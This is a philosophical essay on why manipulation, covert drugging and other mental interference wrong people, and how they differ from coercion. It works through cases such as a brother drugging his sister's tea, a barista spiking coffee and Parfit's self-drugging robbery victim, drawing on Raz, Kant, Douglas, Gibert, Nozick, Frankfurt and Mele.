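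### Raz on how people reach decisions

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that coercion takes away a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". He argued that both subject one person's will to another's, and that because of this they have come to express disregard or even contempt for their targets, whatever their actual consequences. That would explain why Ruth could still complain about a drug that saved her from ruin.

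It is hard to say what counts as perverting a decision. If it means influencing someone by anything other than reasons, it covers too much, including wearing a good suit to a job interview. If it means making someone decide less well, Irving may not have perverted Tonya's decision at all, since fear and loneliness had already distorted it and his trick brought her back to her considered view. The point about contempt is more promising for Daniel's drug, because a person can be insulted without ever learning of it, but it is less convincing for Irving, who may respect Tonya a great deal.

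Raz also defended a harm principle, which he based on autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. He thought the state should punish people only to protect autonomy, because punishment itself invades autonomy. He counted anything that diminishes a person's prospects as harm. Since he regarded manipulation as an invasion of autonomy, he could allow the law to forbid some manipulation that leaves people no poorer or less happy. His principle, like Shiffrin's account, would probably cover years of secret control but not an hour of misplaced trust.

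### Treating a person as a thing

Kant argued that we must not treat people merely as means. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. The lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, because the plan works only while he doesn't know about it. Daniel's plan also works only while Ruth doesn't know about it, because she would discount her trust in him if she knew that a drug was causing it.

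A surprise party also depends on secrecy, but the friends planning it could have asked the guest of honor months before whether she liked surprises, and most people would say yes. Daniel couldn't have got Ruth's general permission to drug her whenever he wanted a signature. So a Kantian has to consider what the target would accept as well as whether the plan depends on secrecy.

Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the charge more specific. She wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and is willing to use a bad reason if it works better than a good one. Taken too far, this objection to manipulation would rule out any appeal to emotion, and critics have complained that Kant's picture of a rational person is too cold. A Kantian can answer that some emotions are themselves responses to reasons. For example, a photograph of a famine may move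 someone to pity, which is an appropriate response to a famine.

Kantians have more trouble explaining why beneficial manipulation is wrong, since Irving isn't using Tonya for any purpose of his own. Massimo Renzo argues in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons for his own ends. On Renzo's view, even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on the target, that she should reach the goal she was pursuing, and so doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This seems right if Tonya might be sincerely changing her mind, but it is less persuasive if she is going back only because she is frightened, since then she isn't freely reconsidering her goal.

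Renzo's account also applies more easily to Daniel's drug than to the flashed word "sign". After drinking the tea, Ruth still reads the contract and thinks about it, and Daniel needs her to do so. When he flashes the word, her reasoning plays no part in her signing, so he doesn't exploit her ability to respond to reasons. Flashing the word still looks at least as bad as drugging her, so Renzo would need to explain that wrong in some other way, perhaps as a use of her body.

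### Lost autonomy

Manipulation can increase the target's autonomy, which is a problem for the many writers who say more simply that manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy. A teacher might trick a student into taking a course that teaches her to think critically and opens up careers she had never considered. Irving, too, helps Tonya live by a decision she made for herself.

A defender of the autonomy account can deny that the teacher and Irving do anything wrong. Or she can say that each of them reduces someone's autonomy for a short time but increases it overall. The second reply explains why an honest method would have been better. But if autonomy is just something good to have, a large enough gain should make up for the loss, and Ruth would have no complaint if Daniel's drug made her more independent in the long run. Many people would say she still has one. They think autonomy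 should be respected in each decision, even when overriding one decision would give her more autonomy later. If they are right, Daniel wrongs Ruth because he took a decision that belonged to her, however much autonomy she ends up with, which is close to what Ripstein says about the bed.

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), the philosopher Sarah Buss questioned whether manipulation threatens autonomy, because a manipulator normally leaves the choice to the target and relies on her to make it. Buss also argued that autonomous people would not want to be free of all manipulation, because they would then have to give up much of courtship and romance.

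Buss's first point is correct about Ruth, who does choose to sign. But a sailor with a forged chart also chooses her own course, and she ends up where the forger wanted her. People need more than the power to choose in order to reach their own goals. Buss's second point shows that people welcome some manipulation. A defender of the autonomy account can accept this and say that such manipulation doesn't wrong them.

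### Does manipulation wrong people only by infringing other rights?

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. Most philosophers assume that they can describe what makes manipulation wrong without mentioning any other wrong, for example by saying that it makes someone reason badly. Gibert rejects all explanations based on the target's reasoning, citing cases in which one person makes another reason badly and seems to do nothing wrong. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe so that he will take foolish risks. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his insecurity about his masculinity.

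On Gibert's view, Daniel wrongs Ruth by drugging her because she has a right to decide what goes into her body. The friends who planted accurate articles about calories don't wrong anyone, unless they infringe some right we have yet to identify. This view is attractive because it explains why manipulation seems so wrong in some cases and so innocent in others, and because we could apply it without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

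According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibert has to show both that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes a right and that we have independent grounds for believing in that right. Renzo criticises her view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), but the most detailed reply is Parmer's unpublished manuscript *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), which argues that she hasn't established those grounds. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that without a general theory of our rights, Gibert can produce a new right whenever she needs one. It is also hard to see how a right could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating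 them.

Parmer holds that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that it is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it. Knocking someone unconscious is also wrong by default, and boxers may do it to each other only because they have agreed to box. Likewise, a basketball player gives up his claim not to be manipulated when he joins a game in which taunting is normal, and a hostage taker loses that claim just as he loses his claim not to be locked up.

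Gibert anticipated this answer. She argued that if players gave up a right not to be manipulated, then any manipulation of them would be allowed, but it would clearly be wrong to win a negotiation by bringing up something shameful from the other person's past. Parmer replies that people often give up one right and keep others. If you invite someone into your house, he isn't trespassing, but he still isn't allowed to smash the furniture. Likewise, the negotiator whose past was brought up can complain about the loss of his privacy, even if he can't complain about manipulation.

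This is convincing for sport, where the players know the rules and choose to play. Parmer thinks it works for sales too, but a customer who comes in for a tie hasn't agreed to a contest and may not know he is in one. Parmer could say that the saleswoman does wrong him slightly. That isn't absurd, but people who see nothing wrong with her display of suits will side with Gibert.

Gibert and Parmer can agree that Daniel wrongs Ruth when he drugs her. Their disagreement matters most when someone covertly steers another person by talking to her, without lying, touching her or invading her privacy.

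### Those who think manipulation is not wrong in itself

Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is inherently or even typically bad. He thinks it has a poor reputation because we judge it by extreme examples. Much of it helps people get along. For example, a host who laughs a little too readily at a shy guest's jokes is manipulating him, in Cohen's broad sense, but makes the evening better for everyone.

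In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen first argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This doesn't follow, since every case might be wrong for some reason even if no single reason applied to all of them. The argument requires at least one case with no wrong-making feature, and the kindly host may be one. Cohen then argues that manipulation is too important to human life to be even pro tanto bad. But something can be indispensable and still be bad in one respect, as surgery is.

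Cohen accepts that manipulation is often bad, so he still has to explain what is wrong with it in those cases. His view also does little to defend Daniel. Cohen recognises the clearest cases of manipulation by features that include secrecy, the exploitation of psychological weaknesses and unwanted effects on the target, all of which are present when the drug causes Ruth to lose her house. Cohen's opponents should concede that if "manipulation" includes the host's laughter, it is implausible that all manipulation is at least somewhat wrong.

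Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by how good their results are, can explain most of our hostility to manipulation by its usual effects. Cass Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives one such explanation alongside a Kantian one. A manipulator replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider who probably knows less about it. Manipulators also tend to act for their own benefit, and people who find out they have been manipulated become less trusting. These effects give us good reason to dislike manipulation in general, and a consequentialist would expect that dislike to persist when we imagine a case in which everything turns out for the best. It is reasonable to suspect that this happens when we consider examples as artificial as the nap and the undetectable drug.

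But anyone who judges each act by its own results has to accept that the napper did nothing wrong, and that Irving had no reason to look for an honest method if the trick was certain to work just as well. Parmer adds that, on such a view, we can never criticise a person simply for manipulating someone. A consequentialist who judges acts by rules can avoid these conclusions by saying that Irving broke a rule that everyone should follow because it has the best results. She then has to explain why he owes an apology to Tonya in particular and not to everyone who benefits from the rule. She might answer that the best rules give each person a claim against being manipulated, but then she agrees that Irving can wrong Tonya without harming her.

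## What do cases of secretly given drugs show?

When Daniel drugs Ruth's tea, he puts something into her body without her permission. That may be the only wrong he does her, or he may also wrong her by changing her state of mind, in which case she has a right over her mind as well as her body. Philosophers have tried to settle whether there is this second wrong with cases in which someone secretly gives another person a drug or something like one. They change one feature of a case, keep most of the others fixed, and ask whether the act seems more or less wrong.

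### Saline, coffee and magnets

Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, begin with a case that involves only the body. An intruder creeps into your bedroom while you are asleep and injects a tiny amount of sterile salt water into your muscle, with no noticeable effect. He has wronged you just by coming in, as Ripstein's napper did, but the injection makes the wrong worse. The effects of the salt water can't explain why, so Douglas and Forsberg appeal to a right to bodily integrity, which is a right against significant interference with one's body without consent.

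Douglas and Forsberg then describe a barista who thinks one of her regular customers looks a little down, so she slips a mild, fast-acting antidepressant into his morning coffee, and his mood improves for a few hours. In a second version, he looks wheezy, so she slips him an asthma drug, and he breathes more easily for a few hours. Her motive and secrecy are the same in both versions, and the two drugs interfere with his body to a similar degree. But Douglas and Forsberg find giving him the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or at least wrong in a different way. They suggest that giving him the asthma drug breaks only a duty not to interfere with his body, while giving him the antidepressant also breaks a duty not to interfere with his mind.

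Many readers will probably agree, but the two versions also differ in another way. Nearly everyone who is wheezing wants to breathe more easily, whereas people disagree about whether to treat a low mood with drugs, so the barista can be more confident that her customer would have agreed to the asthma drug. We can remove this difference by supposing that the gloomy customer takes the same antidepressant every morning and has left it at home, and that the wheezy one has left his inhaler at home. The two acts now seem much more alike. A defender of the original comparison could say that we hesitate to assume consent to mood drugs because people care about governing their own moods. That may be so, but part of the difference was then about consent, and the comparison shows less than it first seemed to.

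In another of their cases, your leg has been sore since you ran a half-marathon. One evening your housemate, a budding neuroscientist, sneaks into your room and holds magnets just above your scalp, without touching you. She is using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic field changes brain activity, to target the parts of your brain responsible for the sensation of pain. Your leg hurts less over the next few days, although whatever made it sore hasn't changed. She still seems to have acted wrongly, even though she relieved pain instead of causing it.

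Douglas and Forsberg use this case in an argument about the law, where they doubt that rules against unwanted touching could deal with the housemate. As evidence for a moral right over the mind, the case has a weakness, because she may well have infringed your right over your body. In later work, *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) argues that you can trespass on someone's body without touching it. In one of his examples, a guest has far too much oxygen in his blood, which is damaging his organs. While he sleeps, his host corrects the damage by sucking most of the oxygen out of his room from outside. Douglas thinks she has still trespassed on his body, though perhaps permissibly. He counts any significant alteration of the body as a trespass if it happens without consent and by non-psychological means, including magnetic fields. The brain is part of the body,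 so this may well cover what the housemate did with the magnets. She also sneaked into your room, and by dulling the pain she may have led you to run on an injured leg.

### Lucien's gloom

Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, tried to isolate the mental part of the wrong with a longer series of cases in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024). His argument is an inference to the best explanation. He starts from the fact that certain acts seem wrong, compares possible explanations, and accepts the one that explains the most. He uses "right" to mean only that other people owe you a pro tanto duty not to treat you in a certain way. He considers only clear cases of mental interference, in which one person alters another's mental states by purely physical means, with no mental process in between.

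You share a house with Lucien, who has been feeling gloomy and won't see a counsellor. One night, while he sleeps, you place electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain for a few minutes. His mood is much better for a week. You knew the current would have no other effects, apart from those that come from his feeling less gloomy. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien, and he considers five rights that might explain why.

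Douglas agrees that Lucien had a right to refuse and that you wronged him by not giving him the chance, but thinks this explanation is incomplete. If you compliment a stranger on his outfit or tell him off for dropping litter, you also alter his state of mind without giving him a chance to refuse, but you don't wrong him. We seem to have a right to refuse something only if it would otherwise infringe some other right of ours.

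That other right might be a right to control our own thoughts and feelings. To test this, Douglas changes the cause of Lucien's gloom to a brain tumour, which keeps it at a fixed level that he can't alter. Lucien now has no control over his mood for your current to take away, but you still seem to wrong him.

The right might instead be one to independence, Raz's term for freedom from certain kinds of influence by others. Lucien's mood is less independent than it was if you are now partly causing it. To test this, Douglas replaces the tumour with a barista who has been spiking Lucien's coffee after lunch with a drug that makes him gloomy. The barista's interference already accounts for his whole mood, so your current doesn't make him any less independent, but applying it still seems wrong.

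The last two candidates are rights against interference with autonomous thought, which Lucien controls, and with rational thought, in which he exercises his ability to respond to reasons. Either would explain what is wrong in the version with the barista, because a more cheerful Lucien may decide to see his friends again or restart his career. Douglas therefore changes the case so that the barista's drug instead gives Lucien dreams in which he lies on his back, watches clouds and feels somewhat gloomy. The dreams have no story or words, and he never remembers them. Your current makes them slightly less gloomy and has no effect on his waking life. Lucien does no autonomous or rational thinking in these dreams, so you haven't interfered with any. Douglas believes that you still wrong him, "at least mildly".

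You have also put electrodes on his scalp and altered his brain, and Douglas accepts that this infringes Lucien's right over his body. To test whether that is the whole wrong, he imagines a current that changes the brain just as much without affecting any mental state. He admits that such a current may be scientifically far-fetched, but it is possible in principle if different brain states can produce the same state of mind. Using it on Lucien seems to Douglas a less serious wrong than changing his dream, or at least a different kind of wrong. The two currents affect the body to a similar degree, so he attributes the difference to the change in the dream, and infers that people have a right against mental interference as well as a right over their bodies.

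### How much can the dream support?

By this point the argument depends on comparing two very slight wrongs, one of which may never be possible to commit. Douglas relies on his own intuitions about them and reports no one else's. A reader who has already agreed several times that you wrong Lucien may agree about the dream out of habit. Someone who heard only about the dream might object to putting electrodes on a sleeping man, but not to making his dream a little happier.

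One can also agree that changing the dream is worse without accepting a new right. Suppose an intruder leaves a tiny scar on your arm. The scar is worse if it spoils a tattoo in memory of a friend, even though it is no bigger. We can explain this without a separate right over memorials, because a trespass on the body is worse when it affects something that matters to the person. The same could be true of a trespass that affects a person's mood.

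This explanation works only when there is a trespass on the body. Douglas and Forsberg mention hypnotising someone against his will, and aversion therapy in which authority figures show a person distressing images whenever he does something they want to stop. Both seem clearly wrong, and their effects on the body can't explain why. But hypnosis takes away a person's control over his life, and the images distress him, so the familiar explanations that Douglas excluded from Lucien's case can apply here. A better example for Douglas's purposes would be one he mentions only in passing, an intervention that changes the brain too slightly to infringe any right over the body but changes the mind a great deal.

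Douglas also considers whether some other right over the mind could replace the one he proposes. He argues that it can't be only a right against being controlled, because you would wrong Lucien just as much with an unreliable device that happened to work. He also rejects a right that covers only the parts of the mind that belong to a person's true self, since drug-induced dreams that Lucien never remembers are not among them. Douglas is more sympathetic to a right against influences that bypass autonomous or rational thought. He thinks this right would include the one he proposes, because a purely physical process doesn't involve thinking.

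Another objection comes from philosophers who hold that a diary or smartphone can be part of the mind of someone who relies on it. If they are right, tearing a page out of someone's diary would infringe the right in the same way as altering his brain. Douglas is willing to accept this. For readers who find it absurd, he suggests limiting the right to the parts of the mind that aren't in external objects.

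### Owning one's mind

In the argument about Lucien, Douglas deliberately leaves open why people should have a right over their minds. Parmer could object here, as he did to Gibert, that Douglas can produce a new right whenever he needs one. But in *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas also argues from self-ownership, the idea that each person has rights over herself like an owner's rights over a possession. He argues that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, and if we own our minds, we have a right against interference with them.

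Douglas and Forsberg had earlier framed this reasoning as a demand for consistency, building on a remark by Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. People who believe in a right over the body often base it on self-ownership, or on the personal sovereignty that Ripstein defends, because they see the body as the self, part of it, or closely connected with it. The same is true of the mind, which most current accounts of the self treat as more central than the body. So anyone who thinks the saline injection wrongs you because you own yourself should accept at least an initial case for a right over your mind. Douglas and Forsberg say much the same to those who base the right over the body on our interest in autonomy, since interference with the mind can threaten autonomy just as much. They were discussing a legal right, and said they were not convinced that the case for it succeeds overall.

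The appeal to consistency is a good challenge to anyone who accepts the saline case and feels nothing about Lucien's dream. The appeal is weaker if the mind is only "closely connected" with the self. A woman's reputation and her children are closely connected with her, but she owns neither. Someone who doesn't believe people own themselves can also reject the first step. They might think we have a right over our bodies because interfering with the body usually causes pain or injury, and doubt that interfering with the mind does so often enough to justify a similar right.

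Ligthart (2025) points out in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* that ownership also doesn't settle what counts as interference. A stranger trespasses on your field by walking across it but not by looking at it. Such a line is much harder to draw for minds, because we change one another's minds whenever we speak. Douglas draws it by asking whether an influence works through a process that responds to reasons, but that principle needs its own defence.

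### Is the right superfluous?

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, argue that bioethicists can do without this right because concepts we already have, such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights, harm and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, can explain what is wrong with most violations of "mental integrity". Daniel's case seems to support them. He put something into Ruth's body, manipulated her and, in one version, caused her to lose a house she loved.

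Lucien's dream is a possible reply, because Douglas designed it so that hardly any of these concepts apply. But Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel claim only that existing concepts explain most violations. If a right over the mind were needed only for dreams that nobody remembers, policy-makers could manage without it. Douglas therefore has to say that the right also adds something in ordinary cases. He suggests that interfering with the parts of the body that determine our minds may be worse than interfering with other parts. Whether that is true depends on comparisons like the one between the two cups of coffee.

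They also object that some writers define the right so broadly that violations are everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, answers both objections by comparing the mind to a body, a territory or a store of data. He argues that a right to integrity in each case protects a boundary that keeps the system inside it integrated. The mind's boundary differs from those that define our rights over our bodies, our selves or our lives, so those rights can't simply replace a right to mental integrity. He also argues that crossing the mind's boundary without consent isn't always a trespass.

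The comparison with territory makes this easier to accept. A foreign army patrol violates a country's borders even if it damages nothing and leaves within the hour, but foreign radio broadcasts that reach people there don't. Aas would need to explain why the barista's drug is more like the patrol than the broadcast, since a few hours in a better mood don't make the customer's mind any less integrated. Aas could say that the boundary has to keep out all uninvited drugs, because a mind that anyone could adjust wouldn't stay integrated for long. This is a plausible reason for having a rule, but it has the same drawback as Gardner and Shute's defence of the harm principle, because it explains the wrong done to this customer by what would happen if such acts were common.

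Zohny and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, avoid excessive breadth in another way. They think a neurotechnology threatens mental integrity only if it bypasses a person's reasoning in a way that reliably alienates him from his own mental states. A technique that cheered people up without making their moods feel foreign to them wouldn't meet this condition. So someone could believe that mental integrity matters and still deny that what you did to Lucien threatened it.

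Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel raise two further objections that are less damaging to Douglas. They say that talk of rights relies too much on consent, because it implies that intervening in people's brains is permissible whenever they agree. But a right can explain why it is wrong to drug someone who hasn't agreed without implying that it is fine to drug anyone who has. A doctor may still do wrong by giving a patient a dangerous drug that the patient asked for. They also say that the concept of mental integrity often conflates altering a person's mind with reading it, but the right Douglas describes concerns only alterations.

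### Removing the other wrongs from the coffee

The barista does at least four things besides improving her customer's mood. She puts a drug into his body, deceives him about what he is drinking, exposes him to some risk and betrays his trust. She does the same four things when she gives him the asthma drug, so they don't explain why giving him the antidepressant might be worse. But they could explain most of our objection to giving him either drug. We can check by removing each of the four in turn from the antidepressant case.

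Breach of trust is the easiest factor to remove. Suppose a stranger at the next table, on whom the customer has never relied, drops the antidepressant into the customer's cup while he is looking away. This seems no better than what the barista did, and most people would find it more alarming. We may also trust strangers not to touch our drinks, but we are entitled to expect this only because they already have a duty not to do it.

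We can remove the deception by considering a drug that people know about but can't refuse. Douglas's *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* describes cafeteria staff who visibly spray the air with a safe drug that gives people a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. He expects many philosophers to say that this wrongs customers who don't consent. Now suppose the barista tells her customer that she has something to cheer him up, and sprays it at him before he can step away. He knows exactly what she has done, and he still has a complaint. Douglas gets the same result by supposing that Lucien knew about your plan all along and could have locked his bedroom door, but never got round to it. Secrecy makes it easier to act without someone's consent, but the lack of consent seems to matter more.

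Risk is more difficult, because few people can imagine a drug with no risk, and telling ourselves that it is safe may not change how we react. It is easier to imagine a drug that makes the customer safer. Suppose the antidepressant also protects against strokes, so that he is in less danger after drinking the coffee than before, and the barista knows this. He still has a complaint. Similarly, Douglas judges that a doctor who secretly gives someone an effective vaccine without side effects infringes a right, though perhaps with sufficient justification. We may also be reacting to the danger of having people around who drug others for their own good. We can add that the barista never does it again, but we may still react as if that danger remained.

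Bodily intrusion is the hardest feature to remove. Magnets hidden under the counter would still intrude, given what Douglas says about magnetic fields, so we have to use something like sound. In the last version of Lucien's story, you make his dreams happier by playing a buzzing noise that he associates with some good news. Suppose the barista knows which song was playing when her customer heard that his daughter had recovered from an illness. When he seems sad, she plays it too softly for him to notice, and he feels better. The objection almost disappears, and many people would call her kind. It would return if the sound kept him cheerful for a week whatever happened to him, so the strength of the effect seems to matter too. Even sound may intrude on the body. Douglas thinks that a host who plays the sound of frying onions to make a sleeping guest salivate may be trespassing on her body.

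If we remove all four features at once, we are left with something like a busker, a stranger who openly and safely lifts your mood with a song. Nobody thinks buskers wrong passersby. One explanation is that the barista wronged her customer only by doing the things we have removed, chiefly putting a drug into his body. Douglas could reply that people hear the busker's music and respond to it as music, so he influences their minds without interfering with them. We can't tell from these variants which explanation is right, because we would need a case in which someone alters a mind by purely physical means without altering a brain, and there are no clear examples of that.

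### Accepting or rejecting the intuitions

Someone who agrees with Douglas about every case should accept that we have a duty not to alter one another's mental states by physical means without consent, even when the alteration is painless, does no damage and makes the person feel better. On this view, Daniel infringes two of Ruth's rights by giving her the tea, even in the versions where she loses nothing by the sale. Gibert could add this right to the ones she thinks make manipulation wrong. It wouldn't yet help her explain why manipulative conversation is wrong, because nearly all of Douglas's cases involve drugs, currents or magnets.

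The duty might also be quite weak. In "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short post about the book, Thomas Douglas suggests that the wrong depends partly on how important the altered mental state was. A state can be important because much else in the person's mind depends on it, or because she identifies with it. On this view, Daniel probably does something worse than the barista, since Ruth's trust in her brother affects more of what she thinks than a customer's passing gloom does. Douglas isn't sure whether to count later effects too. In his example, someone slips a mood drug into your coffee, and you begin to develop a passion for model trains, partly because you feel less gloomy over the next few days.

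A reader who rejects the judgment about the dream can still condemn Daniel and the barista for what they put into other people's bodies, and can condemn forced hypnosis because it takes away control. She can also base a right over the mind on self-ownership rather than on any of the cases. If she is a consequentialist, she can attribute her unease to the usual effects of secretly medicating people. But if she says that giving the customer the antidepressant was acceptable because it did him good, she will find it hard to explain why giving the saline was wrong, since it did its victim no harm.

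## Does a drug override the will in the way a threat does?

Daniel's drug works by distorting the judgment that blackmail would rely on. This is a reason not to call the drug chemical coercion, even though either method would get him a signature that Ruth might otherwise refuse.

### How a threat gets its result

Most of the modern debate starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition, and Daniel's blackmail meets every condition in it. Daniel wants to keep Ruth from refusing to sign. He tells her that if she refuses, he will tell her employer about her old conviction, which makes refusing less attractive to her than signing. She believes him and signs, partly to make him less likely to talk.

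That last condition matters in a case Kiener mentions in *Coercion*, where a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over his money because he pities the robber. The robber hasn't coerced him, since the threat wasn't part of his reason for paying.

A threat also differs from a warning. If Daniel tells Ruth that the roof won't last another winter, he points out a reason to sell that exists whether or not he mentions it. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, gives the example of an employer who announces that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to deter them, but he is warning them if he would prefer to close and only wants them to know. So a coercer creates a new reason for his victim and relies on her to act on it.

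*Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's description of a research programme led by Thomas Douglas, groups coercion with rational persuasion and incentives because a threatened person still chooses. It contrasts all three with influences that bypass a person's capacity to respond to reasons, such as drugs and bottomless newsfeeds.

Harry Frankfurt wanted an account of coercion that would explain why it excuses people. His *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1973) begins with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may reject the confession as coerced, but the accomplices he betrayed may feel that he should have taken the beating. Frankfurt held that someone who gives in because it seems reasonable has made his own choice and is responsible for it. A threat is coercive in his strict sense only if it arouses a desire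 that the victim can't resist and doesn't want to be moved by. One of his examples, described in the handout *Coercion* (2026), is a person so terrified of bees that he will do anything to avoid a sting, even when he knows the sting would be the lesser evil. Frankfurt thought offers could coerce in the same way. A man might long for fame, wish he didn't, and be unable to turn down an offer of it.

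Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in holding that coercion requires an irresistible desire. His view implies that Daniel doesn't coerce Ruth if she thinks the blackmail over calmly and signs, which is hard to believe. Kiener reports a more promising suggestion, that "coercion" means different things in different contexts. Threatening to break a man's window unless he kills someone wrongfully interferes with him, but it would hardly reduce his blame for the killing. Nozick's definition suits questions about what Daniel does to Ruth, and Frankfurt's suits questions about whether she is to blame for what she then does.

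According to White (2017), the most familiar objection to coercive threats is that the coercer subverts or circumvents the victim's agency. This seems to describe the drug better than the blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that White himself objects to coercion because the coercer makes the victim responsible for whether the threat is carried out. If Ruth refuses and loses her job, she may feel that she brought it on herself. The drug does not burden her in this way, so anyone who objects to coercion for White's reason needs a separate objection to the drug.

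### Three things a drug might do

Suppose first that the drug leaves Ruth limp, and that Daniel closes her fingers around the pen and moves her hand across the page. She hasn't chosen anything. Frankfurt describes a similar case, in which one man squeezes another's wrist until he drops a knife. We may say that the man who dropped the knife was coerced, although he performed no action. Kiener calls this "physical coercion" and uses "volitional coercion" for cases in which the victim acts. Thomas Aquinas drew this distinction centuries ago, holding that a man dragged along by force doesn't move voluntarily, but that acting from fear of violence can still be voluntary.

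A second drug might change what Ruth wants by giving her an overwhelming urge to sign. If she hates the urge and can't resist it, she is in much the same state as the person who is terrified of bees, except that Daniel used a chemical instead of a threat. Frankfurt would probably think this difference irrelevant to her freedom. He imagined a man who takes the right fork in a road because someone will start an avalanche if he takes the left, and another who takes it because he can see that an avalanche would happen without anyone starting it. Frankfurt saw no reason to call either man freer. He cared about how the desire operated in the man, whatever had caused it.

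But if Ruth welcomes her new desire, as she did when a drug made her prefer a flat in the city, Frankfurt can't say that Daniel has coerced her. On his account, a drug that gives her an urge she struggles against is coercive, but one that also removes the struggle is not. The second drug seems at least as bad, so coercion can't be all that is wrong with such drugs.

A third drug might only weaken Ruth's resistance, as the one in her tea does. It wouldn't produce a signature by itself, because Daniel still has to ask for one and Ruth can still refuse.

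None of the three is coercion on Nozick's definition, because Daniel doesn't tell Ruth about any consequence that she then acts to avoid. If we also count physical force as coercion, as many legal writers do, the drug that leaves her limp qualifies, though "incapacitation" describes it more exactly. The drug that creates an urge best fits the name "chemical coercion", if the urge is irresistible and unwanted. Like an effective threat, it gets Ruth to perform the act herself when she would much rather not. The drug in the tea is better called manipulation. It could help Daniel coerce her by making her timid enough to give in to a threat she would normally laugh at, but he would then be coercing her with the threat.

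Someone can also threaten to withhold a drug. Nozick imagined a supplier who tells an addict that he will get no more drugs unless he beats somebody up. Nozick counted this as a threat if the addict could normally expect to be supplied. Daniel could secretly get Ruth addicted and then demand her signature in return for the next dose. That would be coercion in the ordinary sense, based on a need he had created.

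With chemical castration, the pressure and the drug are easier to tell apart. Kiener mentions offers of earlier release to imprisoned sex offenders who agree to take the drug. Some philosophers think such offers may be coercive. If they are right, the coercion comes from the prospect of staying in prison and would exist even if the drug did nothing. The drug changes what the offender wants, but he knows it will and may welcome the change.

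### A man nobody can threaten

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man who escapes a threat by drugging himself, an example he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. Unless the robber gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so they can't report his car's number. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show he is serious.

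The man has read Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some and is soon telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and begs him to go on. Nothing the robber does can now make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he is unlikely to write down a car's license plate number in this state.

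Parfit used the example to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He added that what the man says and does under the drug is still crazy, even though it would be irrational for him to bring himself back to his senses while it lasts.

The example also shows that being open to threats is different from lacking control of oneself. Before he drinks, the man is thinking clearly and cares about his children, and the robber's threat needs both to work. Afterwards nobody can coerce him, but he isn't in control of himself either. Parfit notes that the man might harm himself or the children before the police arrive.

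One might reply that the man stays in control indirectly because he chose to take the drug, much as someone may hand his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking. Suppose instead that his wife sees the danger first and slips the drug into his glass. The robber is just as powerless, and the man will probably thank her later. But this time he didn't choose to become irrational, and he is safe from the robber's threats only because his wife bypassed his deliberation. So the fact that a drug protects someone from coercion doesn't show that it respects his will.

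His wife doesn't control what he does either, since the drug makes his behaviour erratic without directing it toward any goal of hers. A drug can therefore take away a person's control of himself without giving anyone else control over him. Daniel's drug does much less damage to Ruth's reasoning, but it moves her toward something Daniel wants.

### Implanted desires

Philosophers of free will have studied much more drastic interventions. Many of their cases are meant to challenge compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. De Marco says these arguments typically involve an agent whom someone has altered without her knowledge, for example by brain surgery that changes her values. She still meets the standard conditions for responsibility when she acts, so if she isn't responsible, those conditions must be incomplete.

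Beth, the academic whose dean has her brainwashed, comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), which compares her with another philosopher, Ann. Ann works very hard because she has long valued philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. The dean's brainwashers find out what drives Ann, then erase Beth's competing values and implant Ann's. Beth is surprised by the change but approves of it when she reflects. The two women now have matching values and reason equally well, so if autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, their devotion to work would be autonomous in both cases or in neither. Mele thinks that Ann's devotion is autonomous and that Beth's isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

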